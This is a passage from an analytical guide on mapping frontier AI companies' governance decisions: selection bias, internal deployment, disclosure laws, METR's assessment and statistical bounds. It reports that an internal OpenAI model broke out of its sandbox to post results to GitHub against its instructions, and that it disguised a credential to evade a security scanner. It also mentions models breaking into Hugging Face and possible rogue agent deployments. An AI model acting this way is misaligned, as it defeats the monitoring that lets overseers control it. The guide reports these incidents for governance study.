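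Vaughan's method is as useful to a mapper as her findings. She expected hindsight to distort people's memories after such a public disaster, so she spent years reading documents written at the time, especially the records of the readiness reviews, before she interviewed NASA staff. The testimony in Musk's lawsuit has this weakness because witnesses in 2026 were describing events of 2023 or earlier, after everyone had taken sides. Minutes of the Deployment Safety Board's meetings would be better evidence, if they exist.

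Vaughan could read so much about the O-ring decisions because Challenger had become "the most well-recorded disaster ever". She notes that NASA always halted flights to fix problems that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. No disaster followed those halts, and they are much less famous. Studying only the O-ring decisions would lead someone to overestimate how readily NASA accepted risk, and studying only the halts would have the opposite effect.

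### Listing the decisions that must have been taken

Researchers can measure selection bias only if they have an independent list of events. Nobody has a full list of an AI company's decisions, but an analyst can reconstruct much of it, because the company must have made some decisions whether or not anyone wrote about them.

1. List every model the company has released, with its date. Somebody approved each one.
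2. For each release, add the threshold assessments, the judgements about whether the model was dangerous enough to need the stronger safeguards in the company's framework. There is usually one for each type of risk.
3. Add every published revision of the framework, since somebody approved those too.
4. Add the decisions known from announcements, lawsuits and the press.
5. Only then look for evidence about who took each decision, whether safety staff objected and what happened. Where there is none, leave the row in and write "unknown".

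A company that released 12 models in a year, assessed each for three types of risk and revised its framework twice would have at least 50 rows: 12 approvals, 36 assessments and 2 revisions. Here are a few rows for OpenAI:

| Decision | Who decided | Did safety staff object? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch ChatGPT, November 2022 | Unknown; Altman did not inform the board | Unknown | Trial testimony, in TechCrunch |
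| Offer GPT-4 in India before the safety review | Microsoft deployed it; OpenAI's part unknown | Unknown at the time | Trial testimony, in TechCrunch |
| Send a new GPT model to the Deployment Safety Board | Murati, by her own account | Unknown | Trial testimony, in Peters |
| Pause some internal work with Astra, August 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI's announcement |
| Classify Astra as having critical cybersecurity capability, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI's announcement |

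The full table would have many more rows, most of them like the last two. Without the blanks, a reader would see three stories from a trial about Altman's honesty and might take them for a description of how OpenAI releases models.

The list is a minimum, and it overrepresents approvals. If safety staff persuade a company to abandon a model, there is no release date to record. An analyst can recover some of these cases from delayed launches and from models that a company describes but doesn't release, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Most refusals will still be missing, so an analyst can't use the list to calculate what share of proposed releases a company blocks. Decisions about internal use are even harder to list because they may not lead to a launch.

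Some of the evidence for the rows comes from routine documents. Reading a company's system cards in order can reveal that a test no longer appears or that a conclusion about a threshold now rests on weaker evidence. Release dates show how much time the company had between models. Comparing versions of a safety framework line by line shows which promises have changed.

Anyone can find the weakened pause pledges at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta by comparing old and new versions of the companies' frameworks, without a leak or a lawsuit. The Future of Life Institute notes that some of these companies now cite conditions that depend on what competitors do. It recommends that Anthropic reverse the "walk-back" in version 3.0 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Such a change may matter more to a governance map than the events of November 2023, because it alters the conditions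 under which a company says it will stop.

Facts and impressions need to be kept apart here too. Readers can check that the wording changed, but the institute's reviewers were interpreting the changes when they called them "moving the goalposts". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers are prominent researchers who share its concerns. A company could reply that pausing alone would only hand the lead to a less careful rival. The texts can't settle that argument, and they don't show who proposed the change or whether safety staff opposed it. The cells for those two questions stay "unknown", but the table now has a dated row for a decision that caused no public crisis.

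The method works only for companies that publish a framework and leave a record of its versions, which currently excludes Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral. Analysts should save dated copies of frameworks, since a company can replace a web page without keeping the old one.

### Reweighting the visible cases

An analyst with a decision list can correct for the overrepresentation of crises. Suppose a company has had 5 crises, all public, and has made 200 routine decisions, 10 of which are visible. Executives overruled safety staff in 4 of the 5 crises and in 1 of the 10 visible routine decisions. The raw rate of overruling is therefore 5 out of 15 known cases, or 33%.

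Each visible routine decision has to stand for 20 decisions, because only one in 20 is visible. Each crisis stands only for itself.

| Kind of decision | Visible | Overruled | Each stands for | Estimated total | Estimated overruled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Routine | 10 | 1 | 20 | 200 | 20 |

The weighted rate is 24 ÷ 205, or about 12%. Statisticians call this inverse probability weighting because each case counts in inverse proportion to its chance of being seen.

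The length of the decision list has little effect on the result. If the company had made 400 routine decisions, each visible one would represent 40 and the weighted rate would be 11%. The small number of visible routine cases matters much more. If executives had overruled staff in two of those ten cases instead of one, the estimate would rise from 12% to 21%, and with none it would fall to 2%. Even if the ten were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 44%.

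A map should also give the rates for crises and routine cases separately, with the weighted average as an extra, because the average doesn't suit every purpose. Someone who wants to know whether safety staff could stop a release that the chief executive badly wanted should look at the crises, where the staff lost four times out of five, while the routine cases better show how the company usually works.

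More seriously, the weights are right only if a routine decision has the same chance of becoming visible however it turned out. Suppose executives overruled safety staff in 60 of the 200 routine decisions. The company publishes 9 of the other 140 as examples of its careful process. It publishes none of the 60, but one comes out in a lawsuit. The analyst again sees 10 routine cases with 1 overruling and again calculates 12%. The true rate is 64 ÷ 205, or 31%. The uncorrected figure of 33% happens to be closer.

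Without the lawsuit, the analyst would have had nine routine cases, none of them an overruling, and the weighted rate would have been 2%. The rate would have been the same whether executives had overruled staff in 60 routine cases or in 160, because weighting can scale up only observed cases, and the analyst would have observed no routine overrulings.

Earl and colleagues also require the selection to be stable over time. National newspapers seem to have selected protests in much the same way between 1982 and 1991, but a study of local papers found changes within four years. AI companies' disclosure is probably less stable than either. For example, weights calculated from OpenAI's record before its new disclosure rules of September 2026 would be wrong for later cases.

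As with disclosure rates, it helps to separate what the company published from what came out in court. Safety staff prevailed in all nine cases the company published and lost in the only one that came from a lawsuit. One court case is far too few to estimate a rate, but it is a reason to distrust the 12%.

A better sample requires someone other than the company to choose the cases. An analyst could pick ten decisions at random from the decision list and ask the company who made each one and whether safety staff agreed. An outside assessor working inside the company could do the same and check the answers against the minutes. If the company refuses, the map should show 4 overrulings in 5 crises and 1 in 10 visible routine cases, and list the other 190 decisions as unknown.

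## Mapping decisions about internal deployment

A list of decisions built from release dates leaves out what happens before release, when a company's own staff and AI agents may already be working with the model. Outsiders seldom learn when that work began. For every model a company uses internally, a complete map would answer five questions:

- Who approves the model's first internal use?
- Which employees get access to it?
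- What can agents running on it do, such as changing code, starting training runs or reaching the internet?
- Who watches those agents?
- Who can withdraw the model, and who can overrule that person?

The answers matter because a company can give an internal agent powers that no customer's chatbot has. Kwon and Casper (2026) note in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request. Companies can also let internal systems edit experimental code and launch training runs. Stix and colleagues recommended in 2025 that each company create an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board and an Internal Deployment Team to supervise such use. If a company has neither, the map should show who makes those decisions instead.

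### Which models count

Kwon and Casper define internal deployment much as Stix and colleagues do, as covering only systems that nobody outside the company can use. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) object that this leaves out too much. They count any model that does privileged tasks inside the company, even if the public can use it too. Privileged tasks are those that materially shape the company's AI research, development or operational infrastructure, such as writing training code, generating training data, evaluating other models and doing safety research. (*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, whose first author is also called Charnock, is a different paper.)

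The two definitions produce different lists of models:

| Model and its work | Stix and colleagues | Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model that writes training code | Counts | Counts |
| Public model that writes training code | Doesn't count | Counts |
| Unreleased model that drafts advertisements | Counts | Doesn't count |

Cases in the last row are probably rare, since Charnock and colleagues think a model that only its developer can use is very likely to do privileged work. The middle row probably covers many cases. Kwon and Casper report that Anthropic's chief executive said AI had generated about 90% of the company's internal code, and they give Claude Code, which Anthropic sells, as an example of a tool that can work on a company's private code.

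The narrower definition also removes a model from the map once it is released, even if the lab keeps using it internally in the same way. Suppose OpenAI's researchers used Astra to write training code in August 2026 and carried on after its public release on September 3. A map of exclusive models would lose that entry on release day. Stix and colleagues could partly avoid this problem because they define a system as the model plus its surrounding set-up, so a version with fewer safeguards might still count as exclusive. But an outsider could map that version only by knowing it existed.

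A map based on the broader definition should still record whether each model is public, because outsiders can't test an unreleased model and so have a harder time judging what a thief could do with it. Charnock and colleagues suggest calling such models simply "unreleased models" and treating their risks as a related but distinct subject.

Neither definition clearly covers a model that is still being trained or tested. The models that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, not doing the company's work. In a Fortune commentary, former OpenAI director Helen Toner (2026) writes that one of the two was OpenAI's most advanced public model and the other was unreleased. Approving that test was an important safety decision, but a map limited to internal deployment could leave it out under either definition. Labelling each entry "training", "testing" or "internal work" keeps these decisions on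 the map without mixing them up.

### What five companies have published

The evidence on the five questions varies in strength. A rule in a safety framework sets out what a company intends to do. A description in a system card or blog post, usually written afterwards, covers what the company generally does or did. A record documents a particular decision the company made, ideally with the date and the name of whoever made it. The table gives the strongest evidence for each question. The entries for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are based on what the Future of Life Institute had gathered by June 3, 2026, so later system cards may fill some of the gaps.

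| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves first use? | Description: 24 hours of tests before wide use of Mythos Preview; approver unknown | Rule: chief executive or designee, for major new internal agents | Rule: assess high-risk internal uses; approver unknown | Rule: assess internal-use risk regularly; approver unknown | Unknown |
| Who gets access? | Description: wide internal use of Mythos Preview late in its development | Record: paused access to one model, then restored it in limited form | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
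| What can agents do? | Unknown | Description: isolated workloads, restricted internet access | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Who watches? | Rule: central logs that AI searches for problems | Description: automated monitor that alerts three teams | Rule: extra monitoring if the assessed risk requires it | Rule: risk reports that draw on monitoring | No plan found |
| Who can withdraw the model? | Unknown; conditional rule on delaying development | Record: several pauses in 2026; who ordered them unknown | Unknown; dropped its pledge to halt development | Unknown; replaced its "Stop" rule | Rule: "fully shut down the relevant system"; unclear whether this covers internal use |

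Only two of the 25 cells contain a record, and both are OpenAI's.

The best evidence on a first internal use at Anthropic concerns Claude Mythos Preview. Charnock and colleagues report that the company set aside 24 hours to stress-test the model's alignment before deploying it widely internally. That is more than most companies have disclosed, and it lets an analyst draw a control link from the test to wide access. The analyst still doesn't know which person or group would have reviewed a bad result and stopped the deployment. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, similarly mentions a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". "Blocking" suggests that a failed test stops the model from being used, but it could mean only that staff have to wait for the test to finish.

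Companies have written more about monitoring than about any of the other questions. Anthropic has promised an "eyes on everything" state for its internal AI development, in which AI searches central logs for security threats and for worrying behaviour by people or models. This promise applies to the capability threshold Anthropic calls automated R&D in key domains. In the same framework, stricter controls, such as enforcing usage rules against employees "up to and including the CEO", appear only as recommendations for the whole industry. A careless reader could easily record them on a map as Anthropic's own rules. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company adds safeguards such as monitoring a model's reasoning only if it judges the remaining risk of internal use unacceptable without them.

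Decisions to withdraw a model from internal use are harder to map, because the published rules mostly concern development. In its first framework, Google DeepMind said it "would" put development or deployment on hold in some circumstances. In the second, it said its response "may involve" doing so. The two latest versions contain no such commitment. Meta replaced "Stop" at its critical threshold with "Develop with Mitigations". An analyst can't tell from either company's changes who could take a model away from its engineers.

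The institute's survey asked three questions about internal deployment, and the answers add a little:

- *Did outside safety tests come before or after broad internal deployment?* "Broad" meant that many teams had access for normal use. One company answered "before". Another answered "after", and this was evidently OpenAI, because the institute recommends that OpenAI evaluate internal risks before broad internal use "rather than after".
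- *How much safety testing does the company require for broad internal use?* The Chinese company Z.ai said it had formal requirements, but less strict ones than for a public release. OpenAI described its monitoring and said it was strengthening its procedures.
- *Which safeguards does it require?* Z.ai listed several, including live monitoring and keeping logs for at least 30 days. Anthropic replied that its approach was "nuanced" and "rigorous" and depended on the product and the type of harm.

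Z.ai has published no plan for monitoring internal use, so a map made only from public documents would leave "who watches?" blank, but its survey answers list several safeguards. OpenAI's survey answer on timing is compatible with its later statement about Astra, because the survey asked about outside tests and the blocking process appears to be the company's own.

### One decision in detail

The clearest record of a decision about internal deployment is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026). OpenAI had given some staff access to an unreleased model that could work by itself for very long periods. In one internal test, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat system. The task's documentation gave the public site GitHub as the place to submit results, and the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox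 so that it could submit them there. In another case, a scanner detected a login credential and blocked the model. The model split the credential in two, disguised the halves and rejoined them when it needed the credential.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and built a monitor that evaluates a whole session instead of one action at a time. It then restored limited access.

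According to the account, the monitor can pause a session and alert the employee using the model, who can then decide to continue. So for an ordinary alert, the person who wants the work done can override the monitor. That may be sensible when most alerts are false alarms, but a governance map should show it. It remains unknown who ordered OpenAI's pause in access, who agreed to end it and how many people had access. The public learned of the pause several weeks after OpenAI started giving people access again.

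A month later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a different link, in which the default is to stop. When the monitor detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule covers training and tests that use tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of Astra with tools. The post also acknowledges that the earlier monitoring had not covered all training and use of models with tools. A June entry reading "OpenAI monitors its internal agents" would therefore have been correct but misleading about how much the company monitored.

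The summer's other pauses mostly concerned training and research. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that involved running code or using internet-connected tools. For two weeks, it paused its latest models' reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It also held back its largest planned run, which it restarted on August 28. These pauses inside a lab are well documented, with unusually precise dates. But under the label suggested above, most of them belong to "training" or "testing", so the July case is the only full account of a company withdrawing a model from internal work and putting it back.

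An analyst can use the August records to compare a rule with what happened. OpenAI's framework commits it to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold, and paused only the activities that did not meet new security requirements. On August 18, some training and testing of Astra was continuing under stricter controls. The formal finding that Astra was Critical came on September 1. Whether OpenAI followed its rule depends on whether the rule applies when the company cannot rule out that a model is Critical, and on whether it had specified adequate safeguards before the work continued. A fair map entry is "partial pause observed; compliance with the halt rule unclear".

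Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that OpenAI might be the first frontier developer to publicly slow work on a model because of its hacking abilities. Other developers may have slowed work for the same reason without announcing it.

Decisions about internal deployment are more visible than in 2025, when they were more or less invisible. Several companies have now published rules on monitoring, and OpenAI has published one substantial record. Decisions about access and permissions are still close to invisible at four of the five companies, and the published material almost never identifies the people who make the decisions. OpenAI's record came from something going wrong, and nobody has published a comparable account of an internal approval that went smoothly, so the bias towards crises applies inside companies too.

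### What the law sends to officials

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper examined how far American and European rules apply to internal use. They compared the EU's AI Act and code of practice with California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, and identified three gaps.

A law may not make clear whether it covers internal use. The federal bill defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deploying a model that breaks the rules doesn't apply to a model that stays in the developer's custody. Under both state laws, a large developer is expected to review its risk assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively".

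Most rules are written for products with distinct versions rather than systems that change continuously. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains daily and connects to new tools throughout February. By March, the system may be able to do far more, but if the company considered each change too small to matter, it had no duty to disclose any of them. The EU code calls for a new assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, but the company still decides what is material.

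Officials can't ask about a model if they don't know it exists. The federal bill would let them request code, training data and model weights, but only from developers they had already identified. New York requires large developers to register every two years. The registrations show officials which companies to ask, but not which models those companies are running.

The state laws nevertheless produce a good deal of information, most of it confidential. Each requires a large developer to publish a framework that covers catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The company must publish a report on a particular model only when it makes that model available to a third party. Before then, it sends the state a confidential quarterly summary of its assessments of internal-use risk. The laws don't require the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper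 found no mechanism for checking the summaries.

Companies must state in incident reports whether internal use was involved. According to Kwon and Casper, they have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours in either state if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California also protects employees who handle such risks when they report concerns, and requires companies to give them an anonymous way to do so.

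Under the EU code, companies that sign must manage severe risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents, even if they never release the model. They must give officials a detailed report on a model when they place it on the market. Charnock and colleagues point out that this report must cover the model's use in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. For a model that stays inside the company, officials mainly get the company's framework, a high-level description of its processes. Kwon and Casper think the AI Act itself probably covers most such models, since it applies to systems a company puts into service for its "own use", but key boundaries remain untested.

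These duties don't ensure that even officials are informed. Toner wrote in July that no current policy for managing frontier AI risks would have required anyone to tell the public, or even a government, about the Hugging Face break-in. She proposed running today's pre-release tests on the best models inside each company, perhaps every quarter, instead of before a public release.

California officials may therefore know more about internal deployment than any outsider. A public map should record the reporting requirement without guessing what the reports contain, using an entry such as "quarterly summary to the state required; contents confidential". The requirement should not count as evidence of good practice, because the public has not seen the summaries. Nor should the lack of a public report count as evidence of bad practice, since the company may have reported to the state as required.

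### What METR saw inside four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the broadest outside look at internal deployment so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The assessment covered the four weeks from February 16 to March 16, 2026, and worked like this:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw text of their reasoning.
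2. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was going.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. The companies decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose.
5. METR wrote a single public report on all four. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, but had no right to approve it.

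METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them highly robust.

The assessment's design is at least as useful for a governance map as its conclusion. METR (2025) had planned since the previous year to assess each company as a whole instead of one model at a time. The assessment therefore doesn't depend on a release, and METR can repeat it as a company's systems change, which partly addresses the second of Kwon and Casper's gaps. It resembles Toner's proposal, except that it is voluntary. METR tentatively planned another round for late 2026.

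The companies' cooperation came with terms, which METR describes candidly:

- *Silent exit.* A company could leave at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not reveal that it had left.
- *Redaction.* A company could remove any non-public information about itself. METR flagged a removal only if it considered the information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.
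- *Anonymity.* A company could let METR publish a fact without saying which company it concerned.
- *No invited comparisons.* METR tried not to encourage readers to compare the companies on capabilities or safety.

These terms probably made the project possible. There was no template for such an assessment, and a company that feared coming last in a ranking could have refused to take part. In return for discretion, METR got access to models and information that have not been available for any scorecard. It also says the arrangement gave it more editorial independence than its earlier work with companies.

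The terms also hide whether a company withdrew from an assessment. If five companies joined and the one with the worst results left before the end, the public report would cover only four, make the overall results look better than they were, and give no sign of the fifth. Nothing suggests that this happened in 2026, but readers couldn't tell if it had. For the same reason, they can't tell whether xAI is absent from the report because it refused, left, or was never invited.

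METR says companies redacted several "interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims, without any note in the text. METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected these decisions. The absence of criticism of a company in the report is therefore very weak evidence that METR found nothing to criticize.

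If METR attributes a weakness to one unnamed participant, an analyst can't enter it in any company's row. Splitting the blame equally among the four companies would make three of them look worse than they are. The weakness belongs in a note about the industry, along with the main conclusion.

Anthropic could still look worse than the others. METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring in an exercise that an Anthropic employee had arranged separately, and the report includes some of the findings. A reader could therefore find named weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring and none in Meta's because Anthropic had invited METR to look for them.

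For each of the four companies, a map can therefore safely record that an outside assessor had access to the company's best internal models on those dates and that the company stayed to the end.

### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

Companies have real reasons not to publish everything about their internal models. One is that disclosure could help someone evade the monitoring. Charnock and colleagues, who want much more disclosure, describe several others. Publishing the share of computing power used internally could reveal a company's research strategy, and a sudden increase might push rivals to speed up. Details of how models fit into the training process could give away valuable methods. Companies might also examine themselves less closely if they had to publish whatever they found.

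These reasons apply more strongly to some of the five questions than to others. A list of the systems an agent can reach would help an attacker, so a company might reasonably give only broad categories. Naming the employees with access to an unreleased model could make them targets, but giving an approximate number would not. For the questions about approval and withdrawal, an analyst needs only a job title or the name of a committee, which is much less sensitive. OpenAI has already described what its Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response teams do, so this kind of disclosure is possible.

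Charnock and colleagues accept that companies may also hold back details because those details make their safeguards look inadequate, and that no redaction fully solves this problem. Such evidence is missing not at random, so the analyst shouldn't assume that unseen practices resemble published ones.

A delay can help when information will soon stop being sensitive. A company could tell regulators immediately that it has started using a new model and tell the public a few months later. A map can include late answers as long as it records when they arrived.

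### Entering internal decisions on the map

Before looking for answers, the analyst should create the five rows for every frontier model a company is known to have and write "unknown" in each. For companies that disclose nothing about unreleased models, one set of rows for "current best internal model" is enough. Without these rows, a company that never mentions internal use would seem to have no decisions to make about it.

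Each entry needs the date of the decision, the date the company disclosed it and the type of evidence. Here is the start of such a list:

| Decision | When taken | When disclosed | Evidence | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses internal access to its long-running model | Some weeks before July 20, 2026 | July 20, 2026 | Record | Unknown |
| OpenAI restores limited access | Several weeks before July 20, 2026 | July 20, 2026 | Record | Unknown |
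| OpenAI first uses Astra for internal work | Unknown | Not disclosed | None | Unknown |
| Anthropic approves wide internal use of Mythos Preview | By April 2026 | April 2026 | Description | Unknown |
| xAI first uses its current best model internally | Unknown | Not disclosed | None | Unknown |

The delay between a model's first known internal activity and its release is weak evidence about internal deployment. On August 7, OpenAI disclosed that it was working with Astra, and it released the model on September 3, so it had sole use of the model for at least 27 days. The long-running model was solving mathematics problems about two months before the July post, when OpenAI still described it as internal. Both figures are minimums, because a company normally has a model for some time before mentioning it.

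During the delay between a model's internal deployment and its public release, only internal rules and confidential reports govern its use. If that delay lasts 27 days and begins at a random point in a 91-day quarter, a quarterly reporting date has only about a 30% chance of falling within it. Most of the time, officials would get their next scheduled summary after the public had the model.

The delay is much weaker evidence of who was in charge. Safety staff may have held the model back, or the company may have been short of computing power or waiting for a better moment to sell it. Suppose delays of over a month occur at 60% of companies where safety staff can hold a release and at 40% of companies where they can't. Seeing one such delay would raise the probability that the staff have this power from, say, 50% to only 60%. A very short delay is slightly more useful, since it limits how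 much testing anyone could have done between first use and release.

The last step is to ask. Charnock and colleagues list 15 questions for companies, on capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. Several fit the map directly:

- *Access:* Who has access to internally deployed models, roughly how many employees, and how senior are they?
- *Permissions:* Which uses does the company prohibit, and do the models generally work without human direction for seconds, minutes, hours or days?
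- *Monitoring:* What worrying behaviour does the company look for, how does it plan to respond, and has it tested whether a model can fool the monitors?
- *Human review:* What share of changes to the training process does a human expert check, and how?

The paper marks four questions as priorities because they would reveal a lot with little downside. They cover worrying behaviour and the planned response, how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models, safety measures, and human review. They do not cover who has access, so a company could answer all four and still leave that row blank.

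None of the 15 asks directly who approves a model's first internal use or who can withdraw it. An analyst should ask both: "Which person or body approved the first internal use of your most capable model, and on what date?" and "Who can withdraw it from internal use, and who can overrule them?" The analyst could then ask whether anyone has ever done so. One answer option in the Future of Life Institute's survey was having successfully tested a rapid rollback that included internal deployments. OpenAI answered by describing its ability to roll models back globally, citing an update to GPT-4o, a public product. That doesn't establish whether it could withdraw a model from its own researchers as quickly.

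Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changes significantly. An analyst can send the questions on the same schedule. If a company replies that it has told a regulator but can't tell the public, the analyst should mark the entry "disclosed privately", with the date, and leave the practice itself as "unknown".

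## Stating how much the missing evidence could change the map

A careful governance map has many cells marked "unknown", and readers need to know how much filling them in could change the map. Suppose an analyst has looked for ten control links at each of two companies. At Company A, six are present, three are absent, and one is unknown. At Company B, two are present, one is absent, and seven are unknown.

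| How the analyst treats unknowns | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as absent | 60% | 20% |
| Leaves them out | 67% (6 of 9) | 67% (2 of 3) |
| Allows every possible answer | 60–70% | 20–90% |

Counting the unknown links as absent puts A 40 points ahead, while leaving them out gives the companies equal scores. The last row gives the lower and upper bounds on each score, calculated by counting every unknown link as absent and then as present. A could lead by as much as 50 points or trail by as much as 30, so nobody can tell from this evidence which company is better governed.

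The economist Charles Manski proposed this treatment of missing data in 1989. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) explains that the width of the bounds equals the share of the data that is missing, here 10% for A and 70% for B. Leaving out the unknowns means assuming they are missing at random, which Manski thinks is rarely credible when researchers can only observe. For B, this assumes that the three links outsiders know about are typical of the seven they don't.

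The method also works for grades. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) applies it to reviewers' ratings, filling in every unseen rating first with the lowest value on the scale and then with the highest.

Each unknown link the analyst resolves narrows the bounds by ten points. The bounds are not a margin of error, so reading more documents on the three links already resolved won't narrow them. If four of B's seven unknown links were absent, B could score at most 50% and A would certainly be ahead. If six were present, B would score at least 80% and certainly be ahead.

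The bounds also depend on the known answers being correct. If one known answer at each company might be wrong, A's range widens to 50–80% and B's to 10–100%.

The same arithmetic applies to a whole industry. In METR's comparison of twelve companies' frameworks, nine set conditions for halting deployment. If we don't know whether the other three companies have such conditions, then between 75% and 100% of the twelve do. Adding the four AI Safety Index companies that have published no framework, also as unknowns, widens the range to 56–100%.

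### What wide bounds are good for

Statisticians have long complained that bounds like B's are too wide to be useful. According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), William Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys with missing answers in the 1950s and abandoned them for this reason. Manski replies that researchers who can't draw a strong conclusion from credible assumptions should say so, and calls the alternative "incredible certitude".

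A range of 20–90% still shows that B has at least two of the links and lacks at least one. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of the field, criticizes the older view that researchers either learn a quantity exactly or learn nothing of value.

Some readers, such as a customer buying an AI system, have to choose between the companies anyway. One rule Manski recommends is to minimize the largest possible regret. A customer who picks A could lose at most 30 points (if A is at 60% and B at 90%), while one who picks B could lose 50 (if A is at 70% and B at 20%), so by this rule the customer should pick A. That is a reasonable way to buy software, but it is not evidence that A is better governed.

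### Narrowing the bounds with assumptions

An analyst can narrow the bounds by making assumptions about the unknown links. Stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, which Manski calls the "law of decreasing credibility," so it makes sense to start with weak ones.

Some links can't exist without others. Say B's one absent link is a safety committee, and two of its unknowns are the test reports the committee would receive and the committee's right to appeal to the board. With no committee, both are absent, so B's range shrinks to 20–70% without any judgement about B's character.

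A somewhat stronger assumption is that unknown links are no more likely to exist than known ones, because companies prefer to publish good news. That caps both companies at 67%. But B's cap is based on only three known links, and it would be too low if B has ordinary practices that nobody thought worth publishing.

Combining ranges from different sources can also narrow them. In Manski's example, data on the patients of three clinicians put their survival rates at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If all three groups really have the same survival rate, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%. A mapper could combine ranges for a company's decisions in three successive years in the same way, but only by assuming that the company behaved the same way throughout. That would be hard to defend if the company had rewritten its safety framework during those years. If the ranges had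 no value in common, the assumption would be false.

To get a single number, the analyst needs a much stronger assumption. One option is the Bayesian reading of silence, which combines the share of companies that have a practice with the chance that a company would disclose it. The table assumes that A discloses 60% of its links and B discloses 20%.

| Assumption about unknown links | Company A | Company B | Who leads |
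|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60–70% | 20–90% | Can't tell |
| B has no committee, so two more links are absent | 60–70% | 20–70% | Can't tell |
| They exist no more often than known links | 60–67% | 20–67% | Can't tell |
| Half of all companies have each link | 63% | 51% | A |
| 80% of all companies have each link | 66% | 73% | B |

The order of A and B reverses between the last two rows, although the analyst's observations of both companies are the same. An analyst will rank B first if they assume that more than about 69% of companies have these links, and A first if they assume a lower share. The order therefore depends on the assumed share, which can't be determined from the public record.

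A map that ranks A first on this basis should therefore give the 69% next to the ranking, so that readers can decide whether their own estimate is above or below it.

Analysts can also relax an assumption by degrees, as *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models* (2018) does with one that is common in economics. Leaving out the unknown links gave both companies 67%, but this assumes that unknown links exist as often as known ones. If the two rates may differ by up to ten percentage points, A's score is 66–68% and B's is 60–74%, so even a small error in the assumption can break the tie.

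### Estimating unseen incidents from overlapping lists

Worst-case bounds don't work for incident counts, because the number of unreported incidents has no upper limit. Capture-recapture, the method epidemiologists use to find gaps in disease registers, can estimate that number instead.

Suppose an outside tester lists 9 faults at a company, the company's staff list 6, and 3 are on both lists. The estimate is then 18:

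estimated total = first list × second list ÷ overlap = 9 × 6 ÷ 3 = 18

The two lists contain 12 different faults between them, so about 6 remain unseen.

With numbers this small, a difference of one shared fault changes the estimate a lot. If the lists had shared 2 faults, the estimate would have been 27, and if they had shared 4, it would have been 13 or 14. Chapman's standard correction for small counts gives 16.5 in the original example, but the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to about 24.

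The method also requires the lists to be independent. If the company's staff read the tester's list and copy 4 more faults from it, their list has 10 faults and the overlap is 7, so the estimate falls to about 13. If they copy the whole list, the estimate falls to 12, which suggests that nobody has missed anything, even though the same 6 faults are still unseen.

The opposite error occurs when being on one list makes a case less likely to be on the other. *A new integrated likelihood for estimating population size in dependent dual-record system* (2019) discusses police and hospital records of children injured on the roads in Northumbria, England. Very few children appeared in both, and treating the records as independent produced estimates that were far too high. Estimates of the number of faults would similarly be too high if an AI company didn't bother to publish those it expected its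 tester to announce.

The analyst can't detect these errors from the result alone. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested capture-recapture on AI agents' actions in an experiment where the true number was known. The estimates were good under the right conditions, but when the gaps in the logs depended on what the agent had done, the estimates could be badly wrong while looking just as precise. Theodoro concludes that the way to check the conditions is to review how the logs are made.

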